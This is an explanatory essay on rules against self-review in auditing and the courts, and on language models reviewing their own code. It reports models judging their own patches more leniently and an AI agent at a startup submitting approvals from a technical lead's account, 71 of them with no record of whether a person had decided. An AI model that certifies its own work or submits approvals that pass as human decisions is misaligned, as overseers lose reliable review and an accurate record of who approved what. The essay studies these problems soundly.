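# Rules against reviewing your own work, and how well language models critique their own outputs

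## What self-review is and why rules forbid it

Self-review means judging your own work or decisions. An accountant would be doing this if she kept a company's books all year and then audited them, examining the accounts and giving investors an opinion on whether they are sound. A programmer would be requesting it if he had a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, write a patch (a small change to a program's code) to repair a bug, and then asked the model in his next message whether the patch was fit to go into the product.

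The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, does not count accountants as independent if they or their firm did the client's bookkeeping, so with a few narrow exceptions they may not audit a company whose shares trade publicly in the United States. These accountants know the books unusually well, and their opinion is still worth considering. But the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which restated the rule in 2000, explains that it is "hard to maintain the requisite objectivity" about one's own work, especially where finding an error would cast doubt on the bookkeeping. Similar rules keep judges from deciding their own cases and require some manufacturers to get outside approval for their products.

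Rules cover the patch too. Many programmers use GitHub, a website where they propose changes as "pull requests", which colleagues can inspect before anyone merges them into the product. A team can require one or more approvals before a merge. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says that programmers cannot approve their own pull requests. If a programmer has Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, write the change, that programmer's approval does not count toward the required number, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells the team to find another reviewer.

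In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full review to pull requests opened by Copilot's own coding agent. Five days later, GitHub announced that administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and the announcement does not exclude code that Copilot wrote.

AI products were reviewing their own output well before that. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026 and found 208,145 pull requests that the same AI product had both written and reviewed. They detected no AI review on more than nine in ten of the AI-written pull requests they identified. But when a Copilot pull request did get an AI review, Copilot was the reviewer 95.7% of the time. People may also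 have looked at many of these changes, but the data cover only the AI reviews.

### Stake, prior involvement and shared habits

An accountant who audits her own bookkeeping has several problems at once, and rules tend to treat them together. She has a stake, meaning she could gain or lose something by the verdict, such as money, reputation or the success of a cause. Here she has one because any error she finds is her own. She also has prior involvement, meaning she helped make the work or decision under review, and this would be true even if the verdict could not affect her. Finally, she brings the same knowledge, training and habits to the audit that she brought to the bookkeeping. If she misunderstands how to record a lease, she will record it wrongly and then miss the error when she audits it.

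Small changes to the case show that these can occur separately. An auditor who owns shares in the company and has never worked on its books has a stake but no prior involvement. A bookkeeper who left years ago, and whose entries nobody could trace to her, has prior involvement but hardly any stake. A stranger who learned accounting from the same textbook, with the same mistake about leases, has neither, but she will also approve the incorrect lease entry.

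Accounting rules treat having an interest in the outcome and reviewing your own work as separate problems. The code of ethics of IESBA, the international board that sets ethics standards for accountants, lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgment. A "self-interest threat" is the danger that a financial or other interest will sway her. A "self-review threat" is the danger that she will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment or piece of work that she now has to rely on, whether or not she has an interest in the outcome. IESBA's example is an accountant who carries out the feasibility study behind a takeover and then decides how the accounts should treat it. American law makes the same distinction. Under the SEC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the regulator considers separately whether a relationship creates a conflicting interest and whether it leaves the accountant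 auditing her own work.

Neither list includes the textbook problem. IESBA comes closest by extending the self-review threat to work done by anyone else in the accountant's firm. It may do so because the firm's name is at stake or because colleagues do things the same way. The definition is consistent with either reason.

The coding model wrote the patch, so it had a part in the work and knows everything the author knows. But what it could gain or lose by approving the patch is much less clear than in the accountant's case.

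There are two explanations for why self-review fails. One is bias from a stake in the outcome. The reviewer wants a certain verdict and, knowingly or not, weighs the evidence to reach it. The other is the shared blind spot, an error that author and reviewer both miss because they have the same knowledge, training or habits. Even an honest reviewer who tries hard can miss such an error. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb raise this worry about AI products that review AI-written code, because related models may fail in the same places, but they could not test it without a record of which pull requests contained real defects.

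### Critique and certification

How much a failed review matters depends on how people use the verdict. A review is critique if it serves only to improve a draft, and certification if others rely on its verdict that the work is acceptable. An audit opinion is certification because investors who will never see the company's ledgers rely partly on it when they buy shares. GitHub has a separate kind of review for each purpose. A "Comment" review offers remarks, and an "Approve" review counts toward the approvals needed to merge. Copilot leaves "Comment" reviews by default.

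The same reviewer can be good at critique and bad at certification. Suppose a patch contains ten faults and the model, asked to look again, finds four. That is useful critique, because one more message removes four faults, provided the repairs introduce no new ones. But if the review also counts as approval, the other six faults go into the product, and colleagues who might have looked for them now have a reason not to.

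Kleene, a review tool in use at the company GA technologies, stays on the critique side. As *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes it, the developer who wrote a change starts the review, several AI agents report possible problems, and the developer records a decision on each comment before human reviewers see the change. If the agents miss something, somebody else still has a chance to catch it. (Kleene's makers call this "self-review" because the author requests it and reads the result. That is a looser use of the word, since the reviewing agents start without the earlier conversation.)

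In practice, a review can shift from one use to the other without anyone deciding that it should. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes this happening at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead, as it prepared for a security audit. The company required every change to the main version of its code to have an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges between 3 and 16 October 2026 met this rule. For 71 of them, however, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an AI agent had submitted it. Some of these approvals passed on a decision Manji had made personally, others rested on the agent's own assessment, and nobody recorded which was which. The company therefore could not offer the 71 approvals to an auditor as evidence that a person had made the decisions.

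A smaller episode at the same company shows how little of a reviewer's critique an approval records. An engineer approved two AI-built changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, recommends that teams deliberately hand certification to AI. It argues that human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of code that AI now produces, which is hard to dispute. It proposes that an independent agent review the code, and that people step in only when the agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set threshold of risk. The agent's verdict would then certify every other change, so the plan depends heavily on how independent the agent is. An agent that had no part in writing the code may still have exactly the same information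 as the code's author.

### How a language model comes to review its own work

That possibility comes from how language models work. The core of a language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for calculating with them. Training sets the weights. Given some text, the network calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A patch of five hundred fragments takes five hundred rounds, and each round uses all the text so far, including what the model has just produced.

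A conversation is one long text of this kind, divided into turns by special markers. User turns contain what a person or another program supplies, and assistant turns contain what the model wrote. The programmer can ask about the patch in her next message, which leaves it in an assistant turn as the model's own work, or she can open a new conversation and paste it into a user turn, where it could be anyone's. The verdict often differs even though the code is identical. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to judge a patch more leniently when it is in their own turn.

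A model starts each new conversation, or session, with no memory of earlier ones. It can draw on earlier work only if a person or the surrounding software includes a record of that work in the new session's text. Bashi AI encountered this problem when its staff wrote down 45 standing corrections to their agents' behavior. According to Manji, 35 of them existed only as written instructions, which a later session would have only if it received the file.

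An accountant can't review her own books as if she had never kept them. The programmer can do something close to that with the model by opening a new session, where nothing in the text shows the model's part in the work. But the model still has the same weights, and so the same knowledge and habits from training. If it misunderstood the bug the first time, it may well misunderstand it again. Changing those habits requires a different model, and even that helps only as far as the two models' training differed.

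One model can therefore do several jobs at once. It can write a patch in one session, review it in another, and act as a grader in a third, giving scores that people use to compare answers or that developers use to train the next model. The instructions at the start of each session determine which job it does. At Bashi AI, every session ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some sessions wrote code, while another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted the approvals.

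Product names don't reliably show whether a model is reviewing its own work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that two products may run on the same model, and one product may run several. In each of their 208,145 pull requests, a product reviewed its own work, and in some unknown share of them, a model did too.

### Where no test exists

Much of this would be harmless if there were always another way to find out whether the work is right. A programmer can often check a patch by running the program's tests, and a failed test is evidence against the patch regardless of who wrote the patch or what the reviewer thinks. Tests are one source of external feedback, which is information from outside the model. Proof checkers, documents and people can also provide it. But a test can miss an error if the model wrote both the test and the patch, because both may reflect the same misunderstanding.

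Both engineers who reviewed code at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic check had passed, "green by luck". The other thought review added little when it meant reading only the code, "like a model would". Two engineers at one startup are a small sample, but they gave their answers separately and the answers agree.

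Much important work can't be checked by running a test, such as a valuation of a company's patents, a legal opinion, or an argument that a new AI system is safe to release. When a model rechecks such work without outside information, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, it has only its own judgment to go on, and anyone who relies on the result has only the model's judgment too.

A bad review is also hard to spot in these cases, which largely explains why institutions forbid self-review rather than punish bad ones afterward. When the SEC first proposed its auditor rules in 2000, it argued that mistaken audit judgments often go unnoticed, and that nobody can trace a particular mistake to the auditor's state of mind. A regulator can't prove bias, but it can see who kept the books, so it bases the rule on that.

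Researchers who study self-review face a similar difficulty, because they can't measure how often a reviewer is wrong unless they already know the right answers. Khullar and colleagues could measure how well models judged their own patches because tests had shown which patches worked. On a task like that, a careful programmer would have run the tests anyway.

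## Judges barred from deciding their own cases

Courts based rules on visible facts, without requiring proof of bias, many centuries before anyone regulated auditors. A Roman imperial decree of 376 ruled that no one should decide his own case, and the emperor Justinian's lawyers kept the rule in their sixth-century compilation of Roman law. It survives as a Latin maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, "no one should be a judge in his own cause". Orth (2023) observes that the right to an impartial judge seems to need no explanation. Judges have spent four hundred years working out how far that right extends.

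The English judge Edward Coke made the most famous early use of the maxim in Bonham's Case in 1610. London's College of Physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison anyone who practiced medicine without its license, and it had done both to Thomas Bonham. Coke objected that this made the college's officers "judges, ministers, and parties" in the same dispute. The college had a financial stake because it kept part of each fine. But Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, notes that the money presumably went to the college's treasury and not to the officers who judged the case. Coke objected at least as strongly to the power to imprison, which brought in no money.

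Later English judges read the maxim more narrowly, and for a long time a judge had to step aside (recusal) only if he stood to gain or lose money directly. Modern courts have widened the rule again to cover indirect financial interests, causes the judge supports, debts of gratitude and the judge's own earlier part in a case.

### Money, causes and gratitude

In Dimes v Grand Junction Canal (1852), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, strictly applied the rule against judges having a financial interest in a case. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had ruled for a canal company against a landowner named Dimes while owning several thousand pounds' worth of the company's shares. The Lords set his ruling aside, although Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced him in the slightest. They then reviewed the lower judge's original decision and upheld it,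 so Dimes still lost.

A judge's stake need not be financial. In 1998 the Lords decided by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, had no immunity from extradition to Spain. The human rights group Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against immunity, and Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, was an unpaid director of a charity that Amnesty controlled. In Pinochet No 2, a second panel set the decision aside and held that a judge who is promoting the same cause as a party must withdraw automatically, just as a judge who owns shares in a party must. A third panel reheard the case in 1999 and again ruled against Pinochet, but on narrower grounds.

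The US Supreme Court widened the rule under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, or fair legal procedure. *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), reproduced by Justia, reviews the Court's earlier cases. In the first, Tumey v. Ohio (1927), a village mayor tried people for possessing alcohol and received extra pay, about $12 a case, only if he convicted them. The Court accepted that many mayors would not let $12 affect their judgment, but it threw out the conviction because the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". In 1972 it applied this reasoning to a mayor who received nothing himself but whose town relied on the fines. In 1986 it did the same for an Alabama justice who cast the deciding vote for punitive damages against an insurer while he was suing another insurer on nearly identical grounds. His colleagues might also have gained a little,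 as possible members of a class action, but the Court found their interest too remote to matter.

Caperton extended the idea of a judge's stake in a case the furthest. A West Virginia jury had awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million against the coal company A. T. Massey. Before the appeal, the state held an election for a seat on the court that would hear it. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin defeat the sitting justice. This was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined, and three times what his own committee spent. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote, refused three times to step aside from the case, and twice joined a three-to-two majority that overturned the award.

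Nobody alleged a bargain, and Benjamin stood to gain nothing from the verdict. Caperton argued that Benjamin would feel a debt of gratitude to Blankenship. The US Supreme Court agreed, five to four, that Benjamin should not have heard the case. It reasoned that letting a man choose the judge in his own case raises much the same fear of bias as letting him be the judge. It considered how Blankenship's spending compared with the rest of the money spent on the election, its apparent effect on the result, and its timing, since everyone could foresee that the new justice would hear Massey's appeal.

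### Why courts do not ask for proof

A party can object to a judge on the grounds of actual, presumed or apparent bias. To prove actual bias, the party must show that something improper influenced the judge. English courts presume bias, without further inquiry, if the judge has a financial interest in the outcome or is promoting a party's cause. For apparent bias, they ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the judge was biased, a test the House of Lords settled in Porter v Magill in 2001.

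American law has similar categories. By statute, a federal judge must step aside if she has a financial interest in a party, however small, or if her impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". The constitutional test for disqualification, which also binds state courts, is harder to meet because the probability of actual bias, for an average judge in that position, must be too high to tolerate.

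Benjamin wrote four opinions explaining why he could hear the case, and he complained that Caperton had offered only a subjective belief that he was biased. The Supreme Court did not question his sincerity. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in the Court's opinion (reproduced by Justia) that a judge examines his own motives in private, that other courts cannot easily review that inquiry, and that the judge may misread his motives. A rule that required proof of bias would therefore miss judges who are unaware of their bias.

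Other reasons for the rule apply even to a judge who gets the answer right. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* (2017), on the blog Take Care, lists three dangers in judging your own case: you may get it wrong, the power may corrupt you, and other people will find it hard to believe the result. Its example is an official who fires the person investigating him because he knows he is innocent. He may well be innocent, but he has removed other people's means of finding out.

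Such a rule is vague. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting in Caperton, listed 40 questions that he thought the majority had left open. According to *When Should a Judge Not Be a Judge*, in the London Review of Books, some of them were contrived, but there was a serious underlying concern that if the threshold for removing judges falls too low, parties will never stop trying to remove them. Kennedy replied that the Court's earlier rulings had not brought a flood of motions, and that Caperton's facts were extreme. His reply addresses the worry about excessive motions better than the vagueness, since a judge whose donor had spent a third as much would still not know whether to step aside.

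### An earlier part in the case

In re Murchison (1955) concerned a judge who tried people he had charged himself, though he had no financial stake in the outcome. Michigan law allowed a judge to act as a "one-man grand jury", questioning witnesses in secret to decide whether to bring charges. The judge charged one witness with perjury because he disbelieved him, and another with contempt for refusing to answer without a lawyer. He then tried and convicted both men. The Supreme Court set the convictions aside, saying that a judge could hardly put what had happened in the secret session out of his mind, and that after taking part in the accusation he could not be "wholly disinterested" in whether the accused went free.

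The first reason concerns prior involvement, because the judge brought impressions from the earlier proceeding into the trial. The second is closer to a stake in the outcome, because an acquittal would suggest that he had been wrong to bring the charge. The Court didn't need to separate the two, since both led to the same conclusion.

Congress has treated prior involvement alone as a reason to keep a judge off an appeal. In the nineteenth century, the panel for a federal appeal often included the judge who had made the ruling, and he was expected to review it impartially. Congress barred this in its new courts of appeals in 1891, and the present statute forbids a judge to hear an appeal from a case or issue "tried by him". The ban applies whether or not the judge cares about the outcome, and even if he would gladly correct his own mistake.

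Williams v. Pennsylvania also involved both problems. In 1986 Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's district attorney, approved his staff's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Decades later a state judge found that the prosecution had withheld evidence, and stopped the execution. The state appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was now chief justice. He refused to step aside and joined his colleagues in reinstating the death sentence. In 2016 the US Supreme Court ruled, five to three, that he should not have taken part, because he had been personally involved in a critical decision in the case. The ruling applied even though the state court would have reached the same result without his vote, because judges on a panel deliberate together and no one can tell how far one of them influenced the others.

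The majority thought a former prosecutor might be psychologically wedded to his earlier decision. A dissent argued from history that in early America "a judge was disqualified for direct pecuniary interest and for nothing else". Federalist Society's *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, a commentary on the case, correctly objects that this leaves the psychological point unanswered. Although old practice can show what the framers of the Constitution took for granted, it can't show that Castille was able to review his own decision impartially.

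The law does not treat every earlier involvement as a problem. A trial judge who has come to think a defendant is a liar after listening to her for two weeks may still sentence her. In Liteky v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court held that opinions a judge forms during the proceedings do not generally count as bias, because forming them is part of the job. It quoted an earlier judge's remark that "impartiality is not gullibility". Murchison was different because the judge had first been the accuser and had learned things in secret that the defendants had no chance to challenge.

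### Where the law allows self-review

The most common exception is the motion to reconsider. The losing side in a federal civil case has 28 days to ask the judge who ruled against it to change the judgment. The judge already knows the record, so she can correct a small mistake quickly. If she refuses, the losing side can still appeal to judges who had no part in the decision.

A federal prisoner who argues that his conviction or sentence was unlawful must usually file his motion with the court that sentenced him, and the procedural rules send it to the same judge if she is available. The usual justification is that she remembers the trial and will not be fooled by a false account of it. Her memory is useful if the prisoner is lying about what his lawyer said in court, but the justification is much weaker if he is complaining about something she did. If she denies the motion, she also makes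 the first decision on whether he may appeal, although he can then ask the appeals court for permission. A state prisoner who brings a similar challenge in federal court gets a judge from a different court system.

Many government agencies write rules, investigate violations and then decide the cases. In Withrow v. Larkin (1975), a Wisconsin doctor objected that the medical board investigating him would also decide whether to suspend his license. Coke had condemned a very similar arrangement in Bonham's Case. The Supreme Court allowed the arrangement, reasoning that a ban on combining these functions "would bring down too many procedures" that worked well in a complex government. Congress bars federal agency staff who investigate or prosecute a case from also judging it, but exempts the agency's heads. Several Supreme Court justices and scholars now argue that the Constitution forbids one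 agency to hold several kinds of power. Herz and Stack (2022) reply that separation-of-powers law contains no such principle.

Sometimes every available judge has a stake in the case. In United States v. Will (1980), federal judges sued over laws that had cancelled their pay raises, and the outcome affected the salary of every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices who decided the case. The justices relied on the rule of necessity, which *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) sums up by quoting an earlier court: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." They awarded the raises for only two of the four disputed years.

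Vermeule doubts that the Court had to hear the case, since it could have declined and left the judges to persuade Congress, as other federal employees must. He thinks the better justification for hearing it is that the Constitution protects judges' pay so that politicians cannot punish them for their rulings, and that this protection would be weak if no court could enforce it.

The same problem arises when judges review one another's conduct. The judicial council of the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, suspended one of the court's own judges, Pauline Newman. *Judges Deserve Neutral Decisionmakers Too* (Keller, 2025) argues that the federal law on judicial discipline has a constitutional defect because at least some judges on judicial councils end up reviewing their own decisions.

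### Who decides whether a judge steps aside

In American federal courts, a judge whose impartiality is questioned usually rules first on the motion to remove her. A higher court can review her ruling, but it defers to her judgment. Vermeule reports two standard defenses of this practice, which are that bringing in a second judge takes time and money and that the second judge knows less about the case. Neither is very persuasive when the question is whether the first judge can be fair, because a short factual dispute about her shares or friendships doesn't require much knowledge of the case.

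Each Supreme Court justice decides alone whether to sit in a case, and nobody reviews that decision. The code of conduct that the justices adopted in November 2023 left this unchanged. It contains standards for disqualification much like those for other judges, but no means of enforcing them, and it allows the rule of necessity to override disqualification. This may be hard to change. Some scholars argue that tighter rules from Congress would violate the separation of powers, and Orth's article sets out the view that a court has no constitutional authority to disqualify one of its own sitting justices.

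Unlike other judges, Supreme Court justices have no one to replace them when they step aside from a case. In May 2025, five justices stayed out of Baker v. Coates, a copyright case whose defendants included Penguin Random House, the publisher of several justices' books. That left four, and the Court needs six to hear a case, so under a federal statute the lower court's decision stood. The plaintiff got no hearing on the merits from the Supreme Court, though he had already had one from lower-court judges who didn't have this conflict.

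### Is impartiality worth its price?

Vermeule uses exceptions like these to attack the maxim. He calls it a half-truth and argues that the designers of institutions should trade impartiality off against other goods. Sometimes no impartial body exists. If courts may not decide the limits of their own power, legislatures will decide the limits of theirs, so one body or the other will judge its own cause.

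In other cases an impartial judge exists but costs too much. Vermeule gives the example of a local tennis tournament that can afford referees only for the final rounds. In the earlier rounds, each player judges whether the balls hit to her own side are in or out. An impartial judge may also lack expertise, as a court might if it took over the work of a medical board. And handing the decision to outsiders can threaten an institution's independence. The framers of the US Constitution worried about letting members of Congress set their own pay, but they worried more about letting the states do it. Alexander Hamilton told them that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid."

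Vermeule leaves open the possibility that self-review is harmful. He recommends asking what protection already exists, how much another safeguard would add, and whether something short of replacing the decision-maker would be enough. For example, the framers let each house of Congress expel its own members but required a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not use the power against its opponents.

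The best reply is that whoever does the weighing may be biased. In *A Fox in the Hedges*, Turley (2015) reviews a later book in which Vermeule extends this approach to constitutions generally. Turley objects that the book neither defines the competing risks clearly nor says how much weight each should get, and that such loose balancing invites subjective or biased judgments. This is a particular problem for the rule against self-review. If judges may decide their own cases whenever the benefits outweigh the danger of bias, somebody has to estimate that danger, and in a recusal motion it will often be the judge herself. A fixed rule that removes her will sometimes exclude a fair judge, but it does not depend on her opinion of her own fairness.

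Another reply is that some self-dealing is wrong even when it does more good than harm. Vermeule cites the argument that a president's power to pardon himself might occasionally serve the country, for instance by sparing a successor the task. Leib and Shugerman's *Fiduciary Constitutionalism* (2019) answers that a president holds power in trust for the public and so may not use it for his own benefit. The paper allows a possible exception for a president who pardons himself in good faith to protect the office from an unconstitutional law. The trust principle explains bans on self-dealing better than it explains the ban on judges hearing appeals from their own rulings, since those judges may have nothing to gain.

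Vermeule seems right about the design of institutions but less convincing about individual cases, where another judge is usually available. The exceptions support this reading. Motions to reconsider, prisoners' motions and agency decisions mostly leave some route, often a narrow one, to a court that had no part in the original ruling. The Supreme Court's recusal practice and the judges' pay cases leave no such route, and they are the hardest exceptions to defend.

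There is little direct evidence on how judges treat challenges to their own rulings, so it is hard to say how much self-review reduces accuracy. The share of motions to reconsider that succeed would not show this, because most of these motions may deserve to fail, and a judge who denies nearly all of them could be stubborn or correct. A better comparison would match federal prisoners whose motions went to a new judge, because the sentencing judge had died or retired, with similar prisoners whose motions went back to the original judge. If the new judges granted more motions, someone would still have to check the trial records to find out whether they had caught more errors or believed more false stories.

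## Auditors barred from auditing their own work

Researchers can study auditors more easily than judges, because US companies publish what they pay their auditors and sometimes have to correct accounts that an auditor approved. Auditors also face a pressure that judges mostly don't, because the companies they examine pay them. Congress passed a broad ban on auditing one's own work only after Enron, a Houston energy company, collapsed in late 2001.

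### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron's accounts for investors. It also sold Enron consulting and internal auditing, which tests a company's financial controls for the company itself. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit". *Senate Prints 107-70*, a U.S. Senate report on the role of Enron's board, puts Andersen's fees for 2000 at about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

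Some of the consulting fees were for advice on deals that Andersen then had to audit. Enron did business with partnerships managed by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, or one of his subordinates. Enron could treat such a partnership as an outsider, and leave its debts off Enron's own balance sheet, only if an independent owner controlled it and had an at-risk investment worth at least 3% of the partnership's assets. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, found that some did not meet these conditions. Correcting the accounts cut Enron's reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million and raised its reported debt for 2000 by $628 million.

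In other deals, known as the Raptors, an entity promised to cover losses on Enron's investments. But only Enron had a substantial stake in that entity, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Powers and colleagues believed that such deals inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in five quarters. They also found that Andersen had advised extensively on the accounting for virtually all the transactions they examined, so it was auditing accounting it had helped to design. Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on just some of those transactions, on top of its audit fees.

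Andersen (2002) replied that bad decisions by Enron's executives and board had brought the company down, and that Enron was trying to shift the blame. Andersen had some reason to distrust the findings, since the three investigators sat on Enron's board and one of them, Herbert Winokur, had been a director during the deals. But even if Enron's executives conceived every deal, Andersen still audited accounting it had advised on.

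The Enron case looks more like bias from a financial stake than a shared blind spot, because at least some people at Andersen had seen that something was wrong. The firm had many concerns about Enron's accounting, but Enron's directors told U.S. Senate investigators that it never passed them on. Fox News (2015) reports that at a meeting in February 2001, Andersen estimated that its Enron fees could reach $100 million a year and concluded that it could manage the risks. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work. It is harder to say how much the consulting mattered, because without it Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose. Andersen did not survive the scandal, and 28,000 of its employees lost their jobs, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

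### What American auditors may not sell

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, bars an audit firm from keeping a client's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, doing its actuarial work or running its internal audit. It also bars management and human resources work, investment banking and similar services, and legal and expert services unrelated to the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator created by the act, can add other services to the list. An auditor may still sell a client anything else, including most tax work, if the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, approves it beforehand.

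The SEC had already adopted many of these bans, with exceptions, in November 2000. Its *Final Rule* gave firms until August 2002 to stop valuing assets and doing internal audits for the companies they audited, and Enron collapsed during that grace period.

The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, which put the act into effect in 2003, bases the bans on three principles. An auditor may not act as the client's management, audit her own work or serve as the client's advocate. In the current rule, part of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, the bans on bookkeeping, systems, valuation, actuarial and internal audit work rest on the second principle. A firm may do this work if it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be audited, because then no auditor will be reviewing her own work. The rule makes no such exception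 for managing the client or acting as its lawyer, which would compromise an auditor even if she never audited the results.

The SEC gave two different reasons for worrying about auditors who review their own work. An accountant who finds an error in bookkeeping her firm did for a client may keep quiet to protect her firm from losing the bookkeeping contract or being sued. The SEC also cited the view that an accountant who has projected a business's future cash flows may be unable to examine the projection skeptically. This could be true even if nobody would blame her for getting it wrong.

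Other parts of the rule deal with money and familiarity, and they apply regardless of who prepared the accounts. A firm loses its independence if it pays an audit partner for selling other services to the company she audits, and the lead partner must leave a client's audit after five years.

### Valuing a patent under the international code

The international accountants' code treats self-interest and self-review as separate threats, but a single service can create both. IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) gives the example of an auditor who promotes a tax-avoidance scheme that probably has no basis in law. Doing so creates both threats, as well as the threat of becoming the client's advocate.

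To see how the code identifies a self-review threat, suppose a company buys a rival, must value the rival's patents, and asks its audit firm to do it. The firm expects the patents to earn $10 million a year for five years, and it discounts future earnings because money due later is worth less than money today. Discount rates of 8% and 12% might both be defensible, but the patents are worth about $40 million at 8% and about $36 million at 12%.

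The firm must first consider whether there is a risk that the valuation will affect the accounts on which it will give an opinion, or the records and controls behind them. This risk exists because the company will list the patents among its assets at the firm's figure. The firm must then consider whether its audit team will evaluate or rely on judgments made in the valuation. The team will have to do so, because auditing the figure involves deciding whether the earnings forecast and the discount rate were reasonable. Because both conditions are met, there is a self-review threat.

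If the client is a public interest entity, a category that mainly covers listed companies, banks and insurers, the firm must refuse the valuation. According to IESBA, no safeguard can reduce the threat to an acceptable level for such a client. For other clients, the code bans the valuation only if it is both significantly subjective and material, meaning that its effect on the accounts is large enough to influence the people who use them. A valuation is not significantly subjective if two valuers following the accepted method would get much the same answer. If either condition is not met, the firm may do the valuation with safeguards, such as giving the job to staff outside the audit team or having an uninvolved colleague review it.

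Before 2021, an audit firm could value an asset for a client, even a public interest entity, as long as the effect on the accounts was immaterial. The revised code removed that exception for public interest entities. Its stated reason is that the public expects more independence from their auditors, but two other reasons are stronger. Deciding what is material takes professional judgment, so the firm would be deciding whether its own conflict mattered, much like a judge ruling on a motion for her own recusal. The firm would also have to decide before doing the work, but as the SEC pointed out when discussing information systems, it may not be possible to know what is material until the accounts are finished.

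The code lets auditors of public interest entities give advice on matters that arise during the audit. An auditor may propose a correction to an entry and later audit the corrected figure, provided management decides whether to make the correction. This is a form of self-review, but an audit would be of little use if the auditor could never tell the client how to fix an error.

### Do companies that buy more from their auditors get worse audits?

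The SEC's 2000 rules also required most public companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for other services. Two research teams used the early disclosures and reached conflicting results.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, examined about 3,000 companies for signs that managers had manipulated profits. Reported profit includes adjustments based on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. The researchers predicted how large these adjustments should be for each company and treated unusually large ones as a warning sign. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services had larger unexplained adjustments and were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts.

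*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied more than a thousand companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the next year is supposed to say so in a "going-concern" opinion, which clients hate because it can scare off lenders. If consulting fees bought leniency, auditors who earned more from consulting should have issued fewer warnings. The researchers found no significant relationship between the fees and the warnings, and suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

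Both findings could be true. A going-concern opinion is conspicuous, and an auditor who wrongly withholds one may soon have a bankrupt client and angry investors. Letting a manager bias an estimate is much less risky for the auditor. But the evidence of harm was the weaker of the two. Fast-growing or merging companies tend to buy a lot of consulting, and they also have unusual accounts for innocent reasons. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted for companies' performance and no longer found the link between fees and unexplained adjustments.

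The two 2002 studies provide little evidence about self-review, because total fees measure what an auditor stands to lose and not whether she is checking her own work. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) tested self-review more directly in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*. They obtained fees broken down by type of service and checked which companies later had to correct their accounts. Companies whose auditors had designed their financial systems or done their internal audits, two of the services Congress banned, were not significantly more likely to issue corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, while those that bought miscellaneous other services had more.

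Later work is also mixed. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, found signs of weaker audits before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at companies that were about to buy more services from their auditors, and no such pattern afterward. This is consistent with the bans having worked, but much else about auditing changed at the same time. Lennox (2016) made a cleaner comparison in *Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?* When the PCAOB restricted tax services in 2005, some companies had to buy less from their auditors and others did not. Lennox found no detectable improvement in audits at the companies that cut back.

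So there is no good evidence that banning particular services makes audits much more accurate. These null results require caution, though, because a correction appears in the data only if somebody discovers the error.

### Leaning toward the client without noticing

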